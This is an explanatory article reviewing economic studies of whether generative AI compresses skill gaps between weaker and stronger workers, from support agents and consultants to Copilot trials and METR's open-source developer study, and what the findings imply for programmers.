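# Does AI Help Weaker Workers Most? What the Economic Studies Imply for Programmers

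## What the 2023 studies found in customer support, writing and consulting

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code or images after training on a large stock of examples. In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, researchers put out three studies of how such software affects people's work. One followed customer support agents, another gave professionals short writing tasks, and the third tested management consultants. In all three, the workers who had started out weakest gained the most. When both weaker and stronger workers have AI, the performance gap between them narrows, which economists call skill compression. The result was a surprise because earlier information technology had mostly favoured skilled and educated workers. It also raises the question of whether expert programmers should expect little from AI.

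Whether AI helps weaker workers most depends partly on how a study measures the gap between them and stronger workers. Suppose a novice goes from two finished tasks a week to three, and an expert from ten to twelve. The gap has narrowed in percentage terms, because the novice gained 50% and the expert 20%, but it has widened in output, from eight tasks a week to nine. The result also depends on how a study measures skill. Baseline skill means how well a worker performed before getting AI, not tenure, job level or years of experience, so a worker with ten years in the job can still have low baseline skill.

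Studies of programmers use some additional terms. Autocomplete tools, such as GitHub Copilot in 2022, suggest the next lines of code as the developer types. A coding agent plans, edits and runs code itself, either interactively with the developer or autonomously on an assigned task. A commit is a set of related code changes saved together. A pull request is a developer's request to merge finished work into the shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed it.

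One more distinction applies to every study of this kind. Some people who receive an AI tool never touch it. The access effect is the average effect of being offered the tool, counting those people (statisticians call it intention to treat). The use effect is the estimated effect on those who took the tool up because of the offer (the local average treatment effect). In the simplest case,

$$\text{use effect} = \frac{\text{access effect}}{\text{share using AI with the offer} - \text{share using AI without it}}$$

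The formula assumes that the offer changes results only by getting people to use the tool. When take-up is incomplete, the denominator is below one, so the effect of using the tool is larger than the effect of being offered it.

### Support agents and the habits of the best

The largest of the three studies is the only one that observed people doing their ordinary jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions for a Fortune 500 company selling business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. The AI tool, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

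The company did not hand out the tool at random. It brought agents on at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because two trainers ran all the onboarding sessions and the budget was limited. The economists used that staggered timing to estimate the effect:

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\, AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of issues agent $i$ resolved per hour in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season, $\alpha_i$ for the agent's own usual level, and $X_{it}$ for months on the job. $AI_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 when the agent gets the tool, so $\beta$ is the effect of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it at 0.30 extra issues per hour on a base of 1.97, or 15%. Without the controls for individual agent and tenure, the estimate was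 24%, partly because the agents who got the tool were already better than those who never did.

To measure baseline skill, the economists ranked agents within their employer on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, and averaged the ranks over three months. With AI, agents in the lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more issues per hour, a gain of 36%. The top fifth showed no significant change in that measure, so the gap narrowed both in issues per hour and in percentage terms. Among the best agents, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. The economists suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted these agents or tempted them to take the easy option.

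Newer agents also gained more, even with skill held constant. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour with the tool, while those with more than a year's experience had no measurable gain. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Many readers will have seen the slightly different numbers in the 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues: 5,179 agents, a 14% average gain, and a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled workers.

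Luck alone can produce a result like this. Agents who happened to have a bad few months before the tool arrived would probably have improved anyway, and those on a lucky run would have slipped back, an effect called regression to the mean. The economists checked for it by plotting raw output for the bottom, middle and top thirds of agents. Output rose in all three groups after adoption, with no slump at the top. That is reassuring, but the check is rough because agents without AI also improved steadily over their first eight to ten months, and that upward trend could hide a modest slump.

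The proposed explanation for why the weakest agents gained most is that the tool passed on the habits of the best. Its makers trained it on past conversations labelled by outcome and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During live conversations, agents therefore saw roughly what a very good agent would have typed, which would help new agents more because very good agents already worked in much the same way. Two findings fit this explanation. Low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones, and agents who followed the suggestions most closely at the start gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks because agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions. On average, they followed 38% of them.

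Software outages made it possible to test whether agents had learned from the tool. It occasionally went down, once because an engineer's load test crashed it, and agents who had grown used to it had to work alone. Their chats during outages were still 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the tool. The saving was small when the outage came a month after adoption and larger after three months, as one would expect if agents were learning. It also appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from early on. But the estimates are noisy, and chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was running. Agents are unlikely to have been faster without the tool than with it, so the chats during outages were probably different, a possibility the economists also raise. The pattern over time is therefore better evidence of learning than the size of the effect.

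The gains also varied with how common the problem was. Payroll, tax and account questions made up half of all chats, and AI cut the time spent on them by about 10%. The cut was 14% for moderately rare topics, those between the 75th and 90th percentiles of rarity, and 11% for the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle the common questions, while on very unusual ones the system had too few past examples and sometimes offered no suggestion. These differences are only a few percentage points, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that, regardless of a worker's skill, the tool helps most with problems that the worker has little experience of and the training data covers well.

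### Writers who handed in the machine's text

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) was a randomized experiment, unlike the support study, which had to draw a fair comparison from a messy rollout. Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers, and gave each two writing tasks from their own occupation. The tasks, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes each. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were allowed to use it. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and participants earned more money for better grades.

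Access to ChatGPT cut the time for the second task by 40%, or 11 minutes, and raised quality by 18%. These figures measure the effect of offering people ChatGPT, whether or not they used it. About 80% of those offered it used it, as did roughly 10% to 20% of the control group, who had found it on their own. Dividing 11 minutes by this 60 to 70 percentage point gap gives an estimated saving from using ChatGPT of roughly 16 to 18 minutes, on tasks that took the control group 27 minutes.

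Baseline skill here is the grade on the first task, which everyone did before anyone was offered ChatGPT. In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades. In the ChatGPT group the correlation was 0.14, so how well someone wrote unaided was a weak predictor of how well they would do with the chatbot. Noy and Zhang's March 2023 working paper, which covered 444 people, reported correlations of 0.49 and 0.25, a slightly smaller gap than in the published version.

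This is the most convincing evidence of compression in the three studies, because the control group makes it possible to separate ChatGPT's effect from luck. Some people who got low grades on the first task were unlucky, and would do better on the second even without AI. The control group's grades show how large that rebound is, and the rest of the improvement comes from ChatGPT.

AI helped the weaker writers most in this experiment, but the stronger writers also gained a lot, because they could produce an equally good press release in much less time. People with low first grades gained one to two points, while people with high first grades kept their grade. Both groups saved about ten minutes, so AI narrowed the gap in grades but hardly changed the gap in time.

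The quality gap closed because nearly everyone using ChatGPT submitted its work with little or no change, so their grades converged. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first output without editing (the working paper had put this share at 68%). Another 53% said they edited, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and most of them for two minutes or less. They spent much of that time replacing a placeholder or moving a sentence. People who spent longer editing got no better grades, and the ChatGPT users as a group scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers had mixed in with the essays. This way of closing the gap differs from the support study, where agents seem to have picked up some of the habits themselves, and it depends on ChatGPT's unaided draft being good enough to submit.

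### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

The third study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when the draft is not good enough. The researchers ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They circulated a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026 with several changed figures. The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, which can look equally hard to a person. The researchers built one set of tasks on each side of that boundary for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in the spring of 2023.

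Every consultant first did a comparable task without AI to measure baseline skill. They were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short course in prompting. On the task inside the frontier, 385 consultants had 90 minutes to develop a new shoe for a neglected market by answering 18 questions, which ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the questions and worked 25.1% faster. Compared with answers written without AI, graders scored answers 29.9% higher with GPT-4 alone and 33.9% higher with GPT-4 and the course. These gains were 38% and 42.5% in the working paper, which averaged two graders' scores per answer, while the published version averages three.

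The gains reported for each skill group were also smaller in the published version. In 2023 the researchers reported that consultants in the bottom half on baseline skill improved by 43% and those in the top half by 17%, a comparison that was widely repeated. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the published figures as 31% and 11%. The gap between the two groups' scores must still have narrowed, because the top half could have gained as many points as the bottom half only if its starting score had been nearly three times as high.

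There is a bigger problem with this split than the revision. It compares the AI users' scores on the shoe task with their own earlier scores on the assessment, and it leaves out the control group. That invites regression to the mean. A reader of One Useful Thing, the newsletter of Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, raised exactly this objection and proposed the obvious check: split the control group in the same way and see whether its bottom half improves too. The article's main text has no such comparison. It does show that a consultant who scored one point higher on the assessment scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe task, once the regression accounts for who had AI. With a link that loose, a good part of the convergence could be luck evening out. (It could also be compression, because the estimate pools consultants with and without AI.)

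The spread of quality scores is another reason not to call AI an equaliser, though Dell'Acqua and colleagues tentatively do. The standard deviation was 0.45 points among consultants without AI, 0.61 among those with GPT-4, and 0.52 among those with GPT-4 and the course. AI users' work was better on average, but the spread in points was no smaller, and relative to the higher averages it barely changed. AI may well have brought the weaker half closer to the stronger half while creating new differences between people who used it well and people who did not.

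The other 373 consultants did a task outside the frontier, and those with AI were less accurate. They had up to an hour to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the notes of interviews with company insiders, and GPT-4 tended to miss them when a consultant simply pasted in the materials. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course. The average drop across the two GPT-4 groups was 19 percentage points. These figures are almost unchanged from the working paper.

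Consultants who took the course, which was meant to help them use the tool, did worse than those who used AI without it, although the difference is only borderline significant. They also spent about 30% less time on the case than the control group. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive than the control group's, and this was also true among consultants who had picked the wrong brand.

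For expert programmers, it matters whether the bad advice hurt strong or weak consultants more, but the main text of the published article does not split the harm by baseline skill. If strong consultants caught the error and weak ones didn't, AI widens the gap on hard tasks and makes baseline skill worth more. If the strong ones trusted the tool just as readily, expertise offers less protection than one would hope. The article does report that consultants who had solved the assessment case were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the main one, and that those with a year or less at the firm were about 12 points less likely to. Both figures pool people with and without AI, so they don't show whom the AI misled. The study that named the jagged frontier also tested only one task beyond it.

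### What the three settings share

The tasks in these studies were all short, and none required workers to deal with the consequences of decisions they had made a month earlier. A support chat averaged 40 minutes, the writing tasks took under half an hour, and the longest consulting exercise ran for an hour and a half.

The work also needed little shared history, meaning knowledge that builds up between particular people working on a particular thing. Support agents took whichever customer came next, and the consultants' shoe company was fictional. Noy and Zhang point out that a short, self-contained prompt could describe each of their tasks in full, and that real assignments are often vaguer. When they surveyed participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their company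 or customers. The support tool did have company knowledge, but it came from a large archive of conversations in which agents had repeatedly answered similar questions. Few problems in a large, old piece of software have such an archive.

The output could also be judged quickly. It was soon clear whether a customer's problem had been solved, and a grader could score a press release in one reading. Code can pass a first reading and fail much later, when another developer tries to change it. The brand case was the closest to that situation in the three studies, and its graders, who had not been told the right answer, gave the AI users higher marks for recommendations that were wrong.

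## Why AI can narrow skill gaps on some tasks and widen them on others

Suppose two people do the same job, and without AI one produces 4 units a day and the other 10. The gap is 6 units, and the stronger worker produces 2.5 times as much. Whether AI narrows or widens that gap depends on how its contribution combines with what each person can already do.

Suppose one worker produces 4 units and another produces 10. AI might add the same amount to each worker's output, say 3 units, by doing a chore that takes them both the same time. They then produce 7 and 13, so the weaker worker gains 75% and the stronger 30%, but the gap is still 6 units. AI might instead speed up everything a person does by the same proportion. If it multiplies output by 1.5, they produce 6 and 15. The stronger worker still produces 2.5 times as much, but the gap grows to 9 units. Or AI might replace the worker's own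 effort. If anyone can hand in an AI draft worth 8 units, the weaker worker does so and the stronger carries on as before. They then produce 8 and 10, and the gap shrinks to 2 units.

In these examples, the AI's work is sound or people can tell when it isn't. Suppose instead that AI drafts ten extra units for each worker, five of them wrong, and each wrong unit a worker misses cancels out a good one. The weaker worker catches one of the five errors, so the four missed errors leave a net gain of one unit, from 4 to 5. The stronger worker catches four and misses only one, for a net gain of four units, from 10 to 14.

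| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap in units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Additive: AI adds 3 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Multiplicative: AI multiplies by 1.5 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Replacement: AI draft worth 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Checking: ten AI units, half wrong | 5 | 14 | 9 | 2.8 |

The stronger worker pulls ahead in both units and percentages only in the checking case. If each missed error removed 1.5 units instead of one, the weaker worker would end with 3 units, fewer than without AI. More accurate AI has the opposite effect. If it got nine of the ten units right and the catch rates stayed the same, the two workers would produce 12.2 and 18.8 units, which is close to the additive pattern. The example leaves out checking time, which can eliminate an expert's gain if reading the AI's work takes as long as doing the job.

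### What the formal models assume

Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, turn the additive case into a formal result that they call skill homogenization. A worker with human capital $h_i$ produces

$$y_i = h_i\phi + \alpha A$$

where $\phi$ is how much the task draws on human capital, $A$ is the AI's capability and $\alpha$ is how useful the AI is for this task. If human capital has mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$, the spread of output relative to its average is

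$$CV = \frac{\phi\,\sigma_h}{\phi\,\mu_h + \alpha A}$$

Better AI increases the denominator of this fraction but not the numerator, so the relative spread falls while the spread in units stays the same. Chen and Meng acknowledge that the mathematics is elementary and that the result depends entirely on the assumption that the AI's contribution, $\alpha A$, is the same for everyone. They justify this assumption by arguing that a novice and an expert who prompt the same model get equally good drafts, so expertise matters only in the editing.

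The customer support study is cited as evidence that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output, but its results look much more like AI replacing some of the workers' own skill. The best agents had no significant gain in issues resolved per hour, whereas an equal addition would have helped them as much as the weakest agents.

Chen and Meng also consider AI that both multiplies output and adds to it. If it multiplies by 1.5 and then adds 3, the two workers produce 9 and 18, so the ratio falls to 2 while the gap grows to 9 units. They attach a condition to this mixed case, but it seems unnecessary, because under their formula adding any equal amount to each worker's output makes the relative spread fall as AI improves. The result reverses when AI and skill are complements, so that neither is worth much without the other. Chen and Meng put difficult medical diagnosis, complex legal strategy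 and architectural system design in that category, but they don't test this claim.

Replacement has its own formal treatment. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model a job as two tasks, and let each worker use AI for a task only if it beats the worker's own skill. In the simplest version, with AI available for the first task only,

$$Y = \sqrt{\max(L_1, A)\times L_2}$$

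where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the worker's skills at the two tasks. Say the tasks are drafting and deciding what to draft, and that the weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both and the stronger 10 at both. As AI's drafting improves from nothing to 10, only the weaker worker uses it, and the gap shrinks from 6 units to 3.7. Past that point both use it, and their output differs only because one of them is better at deciding what to draft. By the time AI drafts at a level of 40, they produce 12.6 and 20, a gap of 7.4 units. (The ratio falls to about 1.6 and stays there, so in percentages the gap never reopens.) An experiment that finds compression in units with one model may therefore say little about the next.

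It also matters whether the same people are good at both tasks. Suppose the stronger worker scores 5 at drafting and 20 at judgment, and the weaker one scores 8 at drafting and 2 at judgment. They still produce 10 and 4 without AI. AI that drafts at a level of 8 helps only the stronger worker, whose output rises to 12.6.

Benzell and Myers count ten experiments and natural experiments that compared stronger and weaker workers. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap, and the other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, found that AI widened it. Their model can explain both results, but it assumes people know when AI is better than they are. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and the consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer in the brand case didn't know. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) drops the assumption and models workers over time. In that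 model, skilled people verify AI's output and extend their lead, while less skilled people rely on it too much and lose some of their skill. With sufficiently capable AI, the workforce can split into high-skill and low-skill clusters.

### How measurement can produce compression

Regression to the mean can make weaker workers appear to gain most from AI even if it has no effect. Suppose one worker usually produces 4 units a month and another produces 10, but a study first measures the weaker worker in a bad month, at 3 units, and the stronger in a good month, at 11. The next month, they return to 4 and 10. If they were given an AI tool in between, the weaker worker would appear to have gained 33% from it and the stronger to have lost 9%.

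Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show that weaker workers can appear to benefit more from AI because of how skill is measured. They measured how far 140 radiologists' judgments of chest X-rays fell from the truth, on a scale of 0 to 100, with and without AI. When they used the same X-rays to measure both skill and improvement, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points more benefit from AI, a highly significant result. When they used separate sets of X-rays for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer significant. Years of experience didn't predict who benefited either. The AI's accuracy did matter, because its errors made the radiologists' judgments worse.

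Grading scales can also make a skill gap look narrower than it is, because they have a maximum score. If AI improves everyone's work by two points on a scale of 1 to 7, a writer who started at 3 moves to 5, but one who started at 6 can only reach 7. This may partly explain why the best writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment saved time but didn't get better grades.

Percentage gains can exaggerate how much AI narrows skill gaps, because a change due to luck looks larger when the starting output is low. If a worker who usually produces 4 units has bad luck and produces 3, returning to 4 counts as a gain of a third.

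### Tests in other kinds of work

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, nearly repeated the customer support study, but with random assignment. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* on 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, who handled problems such as refunds and exchanges on its Taobao shopping platform. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Access to the assistant cut the time taken to identify a customer's problem by 8% and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It didn't change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days.

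The researchers then divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment. The last two columns show access effects:

| Earlier ratings | Chats in which agents used the AI | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | −6.6% | +0.81 |
| Second | 25.3% | −11.0% | +0.19 |
| Middle | 21.9% | −11.5% | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −7.4% | no significant change |
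| Top fifth | 18.3% | −4.0% | −0.28 |

Weaker agents used the tool about twice as often as the best ones, as the replacement model predicts. But the top fifth of agents got worse, which that model can't explain, since they could have ignored the suggestions. These agents' customers were also slightly more likely to return with the same problem.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked, in which agents typically handled two or three chats at once. Among the top fifth, using the assistant increased the time they spent in other chats by an estimated 24%, though the estimate is only borderline significant. They also replied about 9% more slowly, mostly in the later stages of a chat, when the assistant was no longer offering suggestions. More of their customers came back within ten minutes. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because nobody randomized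 how agents switched between chats. Blind trust in the AI is a less likely explanation, because the top agents used only 19.7% of the suggestions that matched the customer's problem and 15.5% of those that didn't, compared with 40.4% and 37.0% in the lowest fifth. So the best agents sent fewer wrong suggestions mainly because they used fewer suggestions overall.

The estimated effects on ratings are probably too large. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so which fifth an agent landed in depended a fair amount on luck. The regression, as reported, removes a daily trend common to all agents but not a separate trend for each fifth, so it doesn't subtract any rebound in the lowest fifth of the control group. Among agents with the assistant, the lowest fifth's average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, almost exactly the estimated effect, while the top fifth's fell from 4.01 to 3.85. Some of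 both changes is likely to be regression to the mean. The usage rates are more trustworthy, because noise in the sorting would shrink a difference in usage between fifths rather than create one.

AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker small business owners in Kenya in an experiment by Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. A randomly chosen half of the 640 owners could message a business adviser built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the rest got standard business guides. The researchers then surveyed revenues and profits four times over two months. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But it lowered performance by about 8% for owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, and raised it by about 15% for those above the median. The final version, published in *Management Science*, reports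 a loss of nearly 10% and a gain of just over 15%.

The researchers compared owners with and without the adviser within each half, so luck in the earlier figures can't explain this. The evidence is stronger for the loss among weaker businesses than for the gain among stronger ones, which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). The difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

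Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions. Otis and colleagues trained a model to guess from an owner's messages which half the business belonged to, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The advice was similar too, with around two dozen suggestions each, but the owners acted on different suggestions. Weaker owners with the adviser were 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention cutting prices or buying advertising, which can easily lose money. Stronger owners described changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a new car wash detergent. This part of the analysis is exploratory, but it fits the checking model well, except that owners had to judge a list of plausible suggestions instead of a draft, and bad choices could hurt their business. David Holtz, one of the researchers, drew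 the same lesson in a Columbia Business School article, saying that people need expertise to complement their access to AI.

In both of these studies, "weaker" means worse at the job beforehand. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, compared people by schooling instead, which avoids sorting them by a noisy test score. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and propose a fix in reply to an email from a fictional boss. Some were randomly given an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for less educated participants and 0.83 for more educated ones. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.55 to 0.14. Scores with AI were still well spread out, so the gap is unlikely to have narrowed just because participants reached the top grade.

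The task took about 20 minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular company, much like the work in the 2023 studies. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant scored well even if they put in little effort, which again suggests that the AI was replacing their own work. When Cruces and colleagues took the AI away and asked follow-up questions about the same problem, the less educated group that had used it scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated one.

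Doing a job well and using AI well for it may also be different skills. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students, mostly engineers, spend three days teaching themselves how language models work, either with ChatGPT or with any resources except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the others 48%. Neither grades nor prior knowledge significantly predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, but skill at questioning it and checking its answers did. Only novices with that skill gained more than advanced students.

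This is the weakest of the four experiments. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, which could distort the comparison. Anand and Idan also describe their key measure inconsistently, first as a self-assessment and later as inferred from behaviour. Finally, an exam after three days of study measures learning rather than job performance.

### What this predicts for software

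A lot of programming is routine. AI training data includes thousands of versions of a login form or a script that converts one file format into another, and automatic tests can often show within seconds whether the result works. A weaker programmer can submit something close to what the AI wrote, and the tests catch many of the errors that would otherwise take expertise to spot. For these tasks, the economic models predict that the gap between weaker and stronger programmers will narrow in percentage terms, and probably in units of output too.

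AI should widen skill gaps where the hard part is specification (working out what the code should do), context (how it fits into a system that colleagues have built up over years) or review (whether a plausible change is safe to merge). On these tasks, AI drafts are more likely to contain mistakes that tests miss, and catching them takes expert knowledge. But experts pull ahead only if the drafts are worth having. Someone who already writes better code than the AI gains nothing by replacing their own work with its drafts, and can lose time reading them.

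Expertise in this sense can be domain expertise, an understanding of the particular problem, rather than coding skill. An accountant who codes badly but knows exactly what a tax program should do is like the worker with poor drafting and excellent judgment, and may gain more from AI than a fluent programmer who doesn't understand tax. Domain expertise becomes more valuable as AI gets better at writing the code.

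Better coding agents could therefore narrow or widen the gap. If agents made fewer errors, checking would matter less, which would help weaker programmers. But once agents write code better than the best programmers do, everyone will use them, and the remaining differences will come from how well people specify and review the work. In Benzell and Myers's model, each further improvement in coding alone then widens the gap in units, and the gap closes fastest if AI improves at all the tasks together.

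## Randomised experiments with programmers

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran the first widely cited experiment on AI and programming speed, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, and gave a random group GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. The task suited Copilot very well. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. That is a 56% reduction, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 89%.

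Less experienced programmers, older programmers and those who coded for more hours a day gained most. These findings are hard to reconcile, since older programmers tend to have more experience, and with 95 people they are weak evidence at best. The task was also routine and had automatic tests that the programmers could see, so expertise could make little difference.

### Copilot at three companies

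A much larger test came from companies that were deciding how widely to adopt Copilot. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials ran between September 2022 and December 2023, when Copilot still offered only autocomplete. Using Copilot raised weekly pull requests by an estimated 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

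That average depends heavily on Microsoft's estimate. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant on its own. The economists weighted each estimate by its precision, so Microsoft's received nearly two thirds of the weight. The manufacturer's received only 6%, although it supplied most of the developers. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial found a 39% fall in pull requests, but the standard error was almost as large, and the records of who had used Copilot were poor. Including that trial lowers the average to 21%.

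Being offered Copilot had a far smaller effect than using it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. Over the first 29 weeks, being offered Copilot raised pull requests by 3.9%, against an estimated 22% for using it, though neither estimate was statistically significant. The ratio of these estimates implies that take-up in the treatment and control groups differed by only about 18 percentage points on average. For their main result, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks when take-up differed most.

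Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. The economists split its developers at the median separately by time at the company, job level, and number of pull requests completed before the trial, which is the closest measure of baseline skill. The table shows the use effects for each half and the p-value for the difference between them.

| Groups compared | Pull requests | Commits | Builds (attempts to compile the code) |
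|---|---|---|---|
| Short vs long tenure | 39% vs 13% (p = 0.21) | 27% vs 8% (p = 0.28) | 35% vs 9% (p = 0.26) |
| Junior vs senior | 40% vs 7% (p = 0.13) | 21% vs 16% (p = 0.77) | 29% vs 13% (p = 0.47) |
| Low vs high baseline skill | 33% vs 24% (p = 0.65) | 28% vs 14% (p = 0.38) | 30% vs 18% (p = 0.55) |

All nine comparisons point towards compression, but none is statistically significant. A p-value of 0.21 means that, if tenure made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The nine comparisons are also not independent, because they cover the same developers, and someone who completes more pull requests usually makes more commits too. For baseline skill, the p-value implies a 95% range from weaker developers gaining nearly 50 percentage points more than stronger ones to gaining about 30 points less.

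The groups are also poor measures of who the weaker and stronger programmers were. Median tenure was between two and four years, so an engineer with fifteen years' experience who had just joined Microsoft counted as short-tenure. The earliest record of job level dates from March 2023, six months into the trial. Even the count of earlier pull requests is a rough guide to skill, because senior managers write little code and so may have been placed in the low group.

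We also can't tell whether the gap narrowed in units of output. Cui and colleagues express effects as percentages of the control group's earlier average, but don't specify whether each half has its own average or both share one. Suppose the low group completed 0.3 pull requests a week beforehand and the high group 1.4. If each group has its own average, the low group gained about 0.1 pull requests a week and the high group more than 0.3, so the gap widened. If both share an average of around 0.86, the low group gained slightly more and the gap narrowed.

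The access effects did differ significantly by tenure, job level and baseline skill. But in the published appendix, Cui and colleagues warn that these differences may come from who used Copilot as well as from how much it helped. If a tool raises every user's output by 20%, and half of junior developers but only a third of senior ones use it, access will raise average output by 10% among juniors and about 7% among seniors, even though users in both groups benefit equally. By the end of the experiments, 82% of short-tenure developers had tried Copilot, compared with 72% of long-tenure ones.

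Some of this problem also affects the estimated effects of using Copilot. The analysis counts anyone who has ever tried Copilot as a user, and long-tenure developers were more likely to try it and then give up, which would lower their estimated gain. The rate at which developers accepted suggestions is further but weak evidence. The less productive half accepted 25.9% of suggestions and the more productive half 24.2%. This difference is statistically significant but tiny compared with the twofold gap in use among Alibaba's support agents.

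The abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* claims more than these results support. The *Management Science* version adds that results vary across the experiments but still says that less experienced developers had "higher adoption rates and greater productivity gains". The claim about adoption is well supported. The claim about productivity rests on a consistent pattern in noisy data, and for pull requests that pattern is weakest when developers are compared by baseline skill, the measure on which the 2023 studies found compression.

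### Experts in code they know well

Another drawback of counting pull requests is that AI can change the count without changing how much gets done, for instance if developers split their work into smaller pieces. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoided this by fixing the tasks in advance. In its study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use it.

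The developers were experts who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% range from 2% to 39% longer. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

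Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line it wrote. In the checking model, experts gain more than weaker workers because they catch errors, but here catching them took time, and the developers could usually have written the code themselves. The AI also lacked information that nobody had written down. One developer gave the example of a particular line that had to be kept to handle an odd case of backwards compatibility.

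AI slowed developers more on familiar work, meaning types of task for which they had rated their experience 4 or 5 out of 5. One maintainer of a specialised part of a project said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me", whereas another developer, who was using a Git feature for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern moderate. They collected the ratings for only about half of the tasks, and they warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. Ratings of how much outside documentation each task required appear to support the same conclusion, but the paper's description of that scale seems to reverse its high and low ends.

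The trial is good evidence that early-2025 AI could slow experts down on demanding code. The work was difficult because the projects were large and had strict standards, but developers had to break up any task that would take more than two hours. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how AI affects designing a large system or leading a project for months.

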